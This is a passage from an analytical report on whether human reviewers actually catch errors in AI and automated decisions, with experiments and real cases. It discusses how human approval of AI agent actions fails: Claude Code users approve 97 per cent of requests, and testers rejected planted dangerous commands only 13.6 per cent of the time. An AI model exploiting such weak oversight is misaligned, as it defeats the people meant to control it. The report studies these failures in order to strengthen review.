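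Congress has not settled whether to continue the Medicare prior authorization pilot. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

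Other buyers can learn from WISeR's payment design whatever Congress does. PHTI (2026), which assesses health technology, argues for paying vendors on measurable outcomes instead of fees that reward enrolment. WISeR pays for an outcome, averted spending, but a wrongful refusal also averts spending. A buyer could remove the reward for refusing by paying the same fee for approvals and refusals. Any payment per case rewards speed, however, so the buyer would also need to adjust the fee for the accuracy of both kinds of decision.

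### Who pays for an uncorrected error

Liability terms can give a vendor or a buyer a financial reason to prefer Bid A, but standard terms often do the opposite. In contracts for AI products, vendors commonly warn that outputs may be wrong and make the customer responsible for checking them. They usually cap what they can owe, often at about a year's fees. Some vendors offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses from other parties' claims, but more often for copyright disputes than for wrong decisions. The customer may also have to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from the customer's use of the product.

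An accuracy disclaimer therefore warns that the system makes mistakes and leaves the insurer's reviewers to find them. If the insurer chose the vendor partly because the system would need few reviewers, nobody has paid for the review that the disclaimer relies on.

The insurer may not lose much by this. Suppose all the extra errors under Bid B are wrongful denials, one in 50 wrongly refused claimants complains, and each complaint costs the insurer $2,000. That comes to $40 per error, well below the $142 it would cost to correct one under Bid A. The insurer also keeps the money it should have paid out, unless a court or regulator intervenes. If the average claim is worth $900, the 270 extra errors cost claimants $243,000 a month. Bid B is then cheaper for the insurer, even though it is much more expensive for everyone combined.

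A contract could change the vendor's incentives by charging it for wrong decisions above an agreed number. In the two-bid example, a charge of $150 per error would make six-minute reviews worthwhile for the vendor if somebody found every error. If the insurer's checks found only one error in ten, the charge would have to be $1,500 per error found. WISeR's recovery of payments is a weak form of this liability because the company gives back its fee, which does not help a patient who spent two months in pain waiting for an injection.

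Vendors can reasonably object to broader liability when the buyer employs the reviewers. A vendor that had to pay for every missed error would be covering losses caused by the buyer's understaffing, and would raise its price or decline to bid. Small vendors could be the first to leave the market. Dividing liability according to control is fairer. The vendor can be liable for an override button that fails, missing logs and an error rate well above the one it declared, and the buyer for giving reviewers only 72 seconds per claim.

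### Blame and the named reviewer

Contracts divide financial liability, but the reviewer whose name is on the letter may still be blamed for a mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

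One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes. Without denying these mistakes, Elish argues that the automation had also shaped what the pilots could notice and do, and that accounts of the crash gave this too little weight.

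The claims reviewer under Bid B is in a similar position. She handles 400 claims in an eight-hour shift and catches four of the 20 that are wrong. When a newspaper reports one of the other 16, the vendor can point to its disclaimer, and the insurer can point to its policy that a trained person reviews every claim. The log shows that she pressed "approve". Both companies can blame her because the solicitation required a named reviewer, apparently as a safeguard.

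Elish's argument rests on a small number of accidents, so it describes something that can happen but does not show how often it does. A good counterargument is that a reviewer whose name will be on a decision has more reason to open the file than one of ten anonymous people sharing a queue, who can each assume that somebody else will. WISeR's clinicians must hold an appropriate licence, and a doctor who could lose it over a reckless refusal may be harder to hurry than a clerk. If organisations stopped naming reviewers for fear of making them scapegoats, claimants would find it harder to get an explanation.

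The reply is convincing when the reviewer is able to check as well as motivated to. If she has six minutes and the claimant's documents, knowing that she will have to explain her decision may well make her more careful. She cannot read the file in 72 seconds, however worried she is, and she may protect herself by rejecting recommendations at random or ticking every box on the form. The insurer can get more from accountability if it also names the manager who sets the quota and lets the reviewer mark a claim "not enough time to check" instead of approving it.

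## What experiments show about required human review

A claims reviewer who has six minutes, the claimant's documents and the power to reject the AI's recommendations may still miss most of the wrong ones. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, made an early and thorough case that lawmakers had assumed, without evidence, that reviewers would catch such errors. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk assessments in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that an official keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

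### Green's argument

Green first criticizes bans on solely automated decisions because adding a token human reviewer is enough to avoid them. Even an official with real power to overrule the system helps only if she can tell good recommendations from bad ones. In most of the research Green reviews, people do this poorly, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

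Policies that call for "meaningful" review tend to also require the official to understand the system and weigh other information. Green objects that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the outputs.

Green argues that if review does not catch a system's errors, requiring it makes a poor system easier to adopt without making it safer. An agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences,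 and those changes are safe only if judges can spot the score's mistakes. Green sees little evidence that they can.

Green also doubts that better training and design can fully solve the problem, because agencies buy algorithms to get better predictions than their staff can make, then ask the same staff to check those predictions. Green proposes that an agency justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed review works, and obtain public approval before using it.

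The claim about people's abilities rests on experiments, but the claim about legitimacy is harder to test. Green shows that agencies and courts defend algorithms by pointing to human review, but not how many would have abandoned the algorithms without it. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. This suggests that people can sometimes review algorithms effectively, and a buyer needs to know under what conditions they can.

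### When a reviewer improves on the system

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

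Research on AI assistance often compares people using AI only with people working alone. An insurer that already has a claims system needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on using the system alone. In experiments, that depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better separately. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

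Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which adding a person to an AI raised accuracy in one task and lowered it in another, although the screen and the AI's accuracy were the same in both. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone again scored 73 per cent, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

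A good system is hard to improve on because, as the benefits agency's example showed, a reviewer can add more errors than she removes. If *e* is the system's error rate, and *c* and *f* are again the shares of wrong and right recommendations that she overturns, she lowers the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system is wrong on 6 per cent of claims and a reviewer catches half of those errors, she can overturn about 3.2 per cent of the correct recommendations before she adds more errors than she removes. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 1 per cent and she still catches half, her limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. The same reviewer, overturning 2 per cent of correct recommendations, would therefore reduce errors in the first case and increase them in the second. An insurer might still want her if a wrongful denial is much worse than a wrongful payment, because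 this calculation counts all errors equally.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and with newer models, the system is probably better than the reviewer for more buyers. The results also varied widely, and researchers chose which tasks to study, so the averages do not predict how a particular claims office would do.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the purposes the AI Act gives it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added numbers under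 time pressure and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

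The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women somewhat. That preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, and among those using the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

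The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their choices partly reflected their own preferences about gender and nationality, whichever AI they had. The overrides neither removed the bias nor improved the choices, though an auditor who saw so many might have taken them for independent judgement.

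In the experiment, the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and could not read a CV or ask questions, so they had few ways to learn anything the AI did not know. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for feedback on past decisions and guidance on when to override the AI.

### Doctors who check language models

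Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people some wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

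*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

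The most detailed evidence on how doctors check a language model comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from a system called CORA and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

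Doctors were much less likely to resist a wrong answer from CORA when a source seemed to support it. Those who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the seemingly supportive sources at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. But the result complicates the case for the links and excerpts that GSA's March draft would have required. A link lets the claims reviewer catch a misread date, but an accurate excerpt that does not justify the denial may mislead her.

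The doctors' improved accuracy also does not show that they improved on CORA's answers. The results for the 192 questions that three doctors rated imply that CORA alone was right on about seven in eight, more than the doctors achieved with its help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from an earlier trial in 2024, in which 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

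### Where people did catch the errors

Some experiments found very little harm from wrong AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6 per cent of observations and improved more often than it fell. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample with AI support. In 38 of these, or about 7 per cent, they dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice.

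These figures look much better than the radiologists' partly because they are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. By the trial's strict definition, pathologists adopted its error to the patient's detriment in 12 of those 120, or one in ten, which is still a good result. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA in 17 of the 48 cases where that could happen. This is 35 per cent of those cases but only 2.3 per cent of all 736 decisions. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower figure, so a buyer should ask what share of the system's wrong outputs reviewers let through.

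Reviewers' expertise and their access to information the system lacks probably explain some of the better results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. A model with additional information predicted those judges' decisions better, which suggests that they were using that information well. The claims reviewer may have a similar advantage if she can phone the clinic. If her screen shows only what the system has already processed, she can outperform it only by interpreting the same information better.

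### People who approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, and many ask a person to approve each action. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quoted an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

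A 97 per cent approval rate, like the police officers' 95 per cent agreement rate with VioGén, does not show whether people have stopped reading, because it does not measure how many requests deserved refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do not approve everything, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. Somebody who glances at a request to list files but carefully reads a request to delete them could approve nearly everything and still be a good reviewer.

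Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

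The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automatic check its default. A full comparison would count the safe commands that people and the automatic check each blocked. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that a buyer should not assume an approval button will stop a dangerous action.

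People with no software background did better on everyday tasks, but still let many unwanted actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the seven. They approved about 73 per cent of all 18 actions, which is far below the approval rate for Claude Code but above the 61 per cent that a perfect reviewer would have approved.

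Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome, while about one in five let it post publicly that the user was away. Yan also let one group set rules in advance. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison between groups is not fully randomized. Still, a buyer that pays for configurable permissions should not expect users to forbid much.

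### What helps reviewers catch errors

Shorter sessions probably help, given how steeply refusals fell in Anthropic's experiment. The evidence on time pressure is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, hurried experts did not give in to wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they did. Neither experiment tested a daily quota over several months, so the detection rates in the two-bid example remain assumptions.

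Some evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Green, otherwise sceptical, cites two experiments in which a step like this improved results. But Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested AI as a first and as a second opinion with 70 clinicians, and both arrangements beat conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). So the order may matter less than supporters of deciding first hope. The dermatologists also answered first and still gave up correct answers. A more certain benefit of deciding first is that the buyer can see from the log how often reviewers change their answers, and in which direction.

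The best-replicated finding is that explanations do little on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations added only small gains beyond those from the AI's advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects. A vendor's explanation screen or confidence score is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight unless the vendor has tested it with reviewers.

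Explanations may work better when people also learn whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies experimentally varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report, by contrast, that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and experience of the algorithm. They call for mandatory tests of human oversight. Feedback is also hard to provide in a claims office,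 where a reviewer may hear about a wrongful denial months later or never.

Training seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. In the Pakistan trial, 20 hours of training did not eliminate the bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. These experiments also provide little evidence on whether it helps to let people reject the AI's output, because nearly all of them gave people that power. The recruiters and lenders had it and still used it badly. The guidance they asked for seems sensible, but Gaudeul and colleagues did not test whether it would help.

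### How far the results carry over to paid reviewers

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases. Paid reviewers, by contrast, can often ask a colleague or request another document, and they may lose their jobs over a reckless decision. They also have months to learn where the system fails, whereas the typical experiment in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no feedback. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well reviewers perform at work.

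Other differences between experiments and workplaces make laboratory results look too good. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in nearly a third of the later images, and the doctors in Pakistan saw them in half of their cases. A claims reviewer whose system is wrong 5 per cent of the time sees 19 correct recommendations for each wrong one, which gives her less reason to stay suspicious. Few participants worked a full shift, while workplace reviewers do the job for months.

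There is less evidence from real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing patients. Their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who received no assessment, which suggests that they were not copying the chatbot. However, the trial does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

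The experiments therefore show the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. Reviewers will probably miss some errors even when they have the time and authority to correct them, and will probably miss more when the wrong answer looks well supported. But catch rates range from 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands to nearly all of CORA's unsupported wrong answers. An insurer cannot choose a figure from that range for its claims office without testing its reviewers on its own claims.

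## Deployment failures and what the purchase had required

Few organisations publish how many errors their reviewers catch, so most evidence from real deployments comes from systems that failed badly enough for a court, an auditor, a regulator or a newspaper to investigate. In some of these cases the buyer asked for no human review. In others an organisation promised review but apparently didn't pay for the time, or gave the job to people who lacked the information or authority to do it. Sometimes a person caught the errors only after they had taken effect. The facts about Michigan are firmer because they come mainly from the state's own reviews, while many of those about health insurers are still allegations in lawsuits.

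### Michigan's unemployment system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decides whether people qualify for unemployment benefits and whether recipients committed fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency commissioned it after unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. An agency in that position has strong reasons to want more fraud findings and little incentive to pay staff to question them.

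The agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible without staff, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeals court decision, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service, more accurate data and stronger data security among the project's goals. The contractors could pursue all three without building a screen where an employee could check an accusation before it went out.

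MiDAS went live in October 2013. It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions that lead to an outcome. If a claimant didn't return a questionnaire or chose certain answers on a multiple-choice form, the software found fraud. The $47 million system also had a fault in how it imported data, so it often generated fraud accusations from incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

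Adding a reviewer might not have fixed this. If the agency had told her to confirm that the questionnaire was missing, she would have confirmed it. If her screen had shown the same incomplete data, she would have seen nothing to contradict the accusation. She would have needed the authority to reject the rule itself, since a missing form is poor evidence of fraud, and a way to contact the claimant.

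A state review later found that 93 per cent of the automated fraud findings it examined were wrong, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. The errors affected at least 20,000 people. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said that using a fully automated system for so long violated federal law and was "completely reckless".

Appeals gave a similar error rate, 92 per cent. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An error rate taken from appeals can be far too high, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But Michigan's own review, which did not depend on who had appealed, gave almost the same result.

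A fuller state review in 2017 found that 85 per cent of the about 40,000 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the about 22,600 in which employees had taken some part. The comparison is rough because, although employees may have prevented some errors, the cases that reached them were probably different to begin with. Even if their involvement explains the whole difference, they still let through false accusations in more than four out of ten cases.

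Claimants' main protection was that they could appeal to a judge after being accused. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station. Many people could not appeal in time because the agency had not properly notified them in 2014.

In the autumn of 2015 the agency said that employees would start to double-check the system's findings, FOX 17 reported. But the agency still depended on the system's developer, FAST Enterprises, to change the software. Bridge Michigan (2021) found that the state kept extending FAST's contract a year at a time, and that one extension in 2020 cost $4.28 million. During the pandemic, about five years after the agency promised double-checking, the state asked FAST for more than 150 changes, including a queue to prioritise cases that needed staff review. In response to a later audit, the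 Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) wrote that its ageing computer system had presented "tremendous challenges" to the agency, businesses and workers.

The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and spent $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, according to Bridge Michigan. It also awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract for a replacement system. The same article cites an audit that found the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. Removing controls makes it more likely that people who aren't entitled to benefits will be paid, and a target that counted only false accusations would not have revealed those payments.

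### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Some of the best-known disputes over human review concern promises US health insurers made to their customers. The most important purchasing document in these disputes is the insurance policy, not a software contract.

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether a test or treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's former chief medical officer, Alan Muney, helped develop it, so the company did not simply buy it from a vendor. In a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, customers say the company's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. They allege the directors took no part in reviewing patients' claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

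The lawsuit followed a March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the summary in Becker's, *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. They would take 6,000 hours at the 72 seconds per claim in Bid B, and 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim.

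One medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Working 160 hours on nothing else, the director would have had 9.6 seconds per claim. ProPublica and the plaintiffs' lawyers concluded that doctors could work at that speed only by confirming the denials in bulk. Dave Jones, California's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds could hardly satisfy the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation".

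Cigna calls the reporting misleading. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes PxDx as a simple process for speeding up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna also says Medicare and other insurers have used similar reviews for years.

This defence has some merit. If a policy covers a blood test for five diagnoses and the claim lists a sixth, anyone can easily see the mismatch, and a doctor has little to add. But if the check is clerical, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer should not describe the check to customers as a medical decision. Somebody still has to open the record to find out whether the clinic entered the wrong code or the patient has an unusual condition.

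Axios also reports that about 80 per cent of the denials that customers appealed were overturned. This figure has the same weakness as Michigan's 92 per cent, but here no general review supports it. Nobody has publicly reassessed the denials that customers accepted, and some appeals probably succeeded because the clinic sent new information. The share of the 300,000 denials that were wrong is therefore unknown.

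On 31 March 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed in part but ruled that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had broken its promise.

Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that care is medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's own history. An insurer may not leave that decision to AI. The law gives patients a right to roughly what the plaintiffs say Cigna had already promised, but it sets no minimum time for reading the history. An employer that buys health cover for its staff could ask for more than the law requires, such as the insurer's median review time for denials and the share of denials that independent doctors would reverse.

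### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Patients and their families have brought a similar case against UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired, to deny cover for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed those based on that wording to proceed (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, US District Court for the District of Minnesota, order of 9 March 2026).

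UnitedHealth's Optum division has said that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The March order left that question for later but cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not prove that the denials were wrong or that software made them. Physicians working under a new policy or a savings target could also have produced it.

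In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether software had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The March order then specified what UnitedHealth must hand over, which includes:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what UnitedHealth expected from it and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- the savings UnitedHealth projected on these claims when it acquired naviHealth;
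- its policies and staff training for claims from skilled nursing facilities since 2017;
- records about the performance, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board, with the members' names.

UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The court was deciding only which evidence is relevant, but its list would also be useful to a buyer before a purchase. The projected savings may be the most important item on it. If a claims system pays for itself only when denials rise by half, a reviewer who overturns most of the extra denials keeps it from paying for itself, which gives her managers a reason to discourage her. The records on pay and discipline could show whether anything like this happened at naviHealth.

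On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The amendment adds a "filed-rate" defence, which the plaintiffs had opposed as more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Under the filed-rate doctrine, courts may not award damages that would in effect change a price on file with a regulator. If the defence succeeds, the court could reject the damages claim without ruling on whether physicians or software made the decisions.

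### Rite Aid's facial recognition alerts

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. When the software matched a customer to an image on the company's watchlist, it alerted employees, who might follow the customer, tell them to leave or call the police.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in December 2023 that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it generated more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. An employee could in principle look at the customer, see that she was a different person and ignore the alert. But according to the FTC, Rite Aid had not trained its employees adequately or warned them that the technology could produce false matches, so they could reject an alert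 but did not know how often they should.

The FTC traced part of the problem to the purchase, alleging that Rite Aid had not asked either of its two vendors how thoroughly they had tested the technology's accuracy, even though one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid also allegedly added poor-quality images to the watchlist and never tracked how many matches were false. A later version of the software let employees report a "bad match". Rite Aid required them to do so but did not make sure they did.

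Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition and settled without a trial, so no court tested them. The settlement bans the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. If it uses other automated systems that rely on biometric data to track people or flag them as security risks, it must add safeguards and stop using any system whose risks it cannot control.

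### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its compliance rules for jobseekers was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's own staff used AI in the work and reviewed its output.

The department had agreed to some of that use. Deloitte proposed a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code, and the department approved it after an internal assessment, according to a letter from Deloitte released by the Department of Finance (2025). Just before delivering the work, Deloitte's team also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Both sides had considered the risks of using AI on the code, the technically difficult part, but the errors they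 had to explain came from what Deloitte called "publishing related tasks".

Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against source materials, and somebody did review the output. The firm published no catch rate, but it admitted in its letter that the review "corrected some errors" but did not identify all of them.

The department published the report in July 2025. The errors came to light after Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). The report cited a nonexistent book on five pages and gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the original version also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent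 references and footnotes.

The department could have found such errors by checking a sample of the references. If one in ten of a report's references is false, a clerk who looks up 20 at random, which might take an afternoon, has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that is false. This check would not reveal a flaw in the code analysis, but a false reference would be reason enough to hold back the payment and look harder at the rest of the report.

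In letters it released under freedom of information law, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) wrote that the last instalment had depended on a final report that met "professional quality standards". It asked Deloitte to return that instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the contract's value, and Deloitte did. The department was able to recover money under this general wording once an outsider had found the errors, but the wording had not led anyone to look for them before the department paid.

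Deloitte told the finance department that its client knew the nature and cause of the errors, but the client said Deloitte had never told it that AI was the cause. Deloitte also maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, while the department thought the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis. Readers who cannot repeat the code review have to judge it partly by the visible care in the report, so false citations weaken their confidence even if the findings are correct.

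Better contract wording was available before Deloitte delivered the report. The Australian government published model AI clauses on 17 March 2025, as AGS's *Legal update no327* notes. The clauses were optional and came too late for the original order, but the parties varied that order on 10 June.

In December 2025 the Department of Finance added AI terms to the templates agencies can use to hire management consultants. Its *Schedule 5* (2025), the template for requesting quotations, lets an agency forbid AI or allow it if bidders declare which systems they will use, for what and how extensively. Bidders describe "governance and oversight" in their own words. One suggested evaluation criterion is the risk a bid presents, including from its use of AI. A bidder that says it will use AI on citations and check each one might therefore score worse than one that doesn't mention AI.

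The Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), the matching order template, makes failing to declare AI use riskier, because the consultant may use only the AI systems the agency has approved, and only as specified. If these terms had applied to Deloitte's order, its undeclared use of AI on citations would probably have been a breach. The consultant also remains fully responsible for the work, whatever AI it uses.

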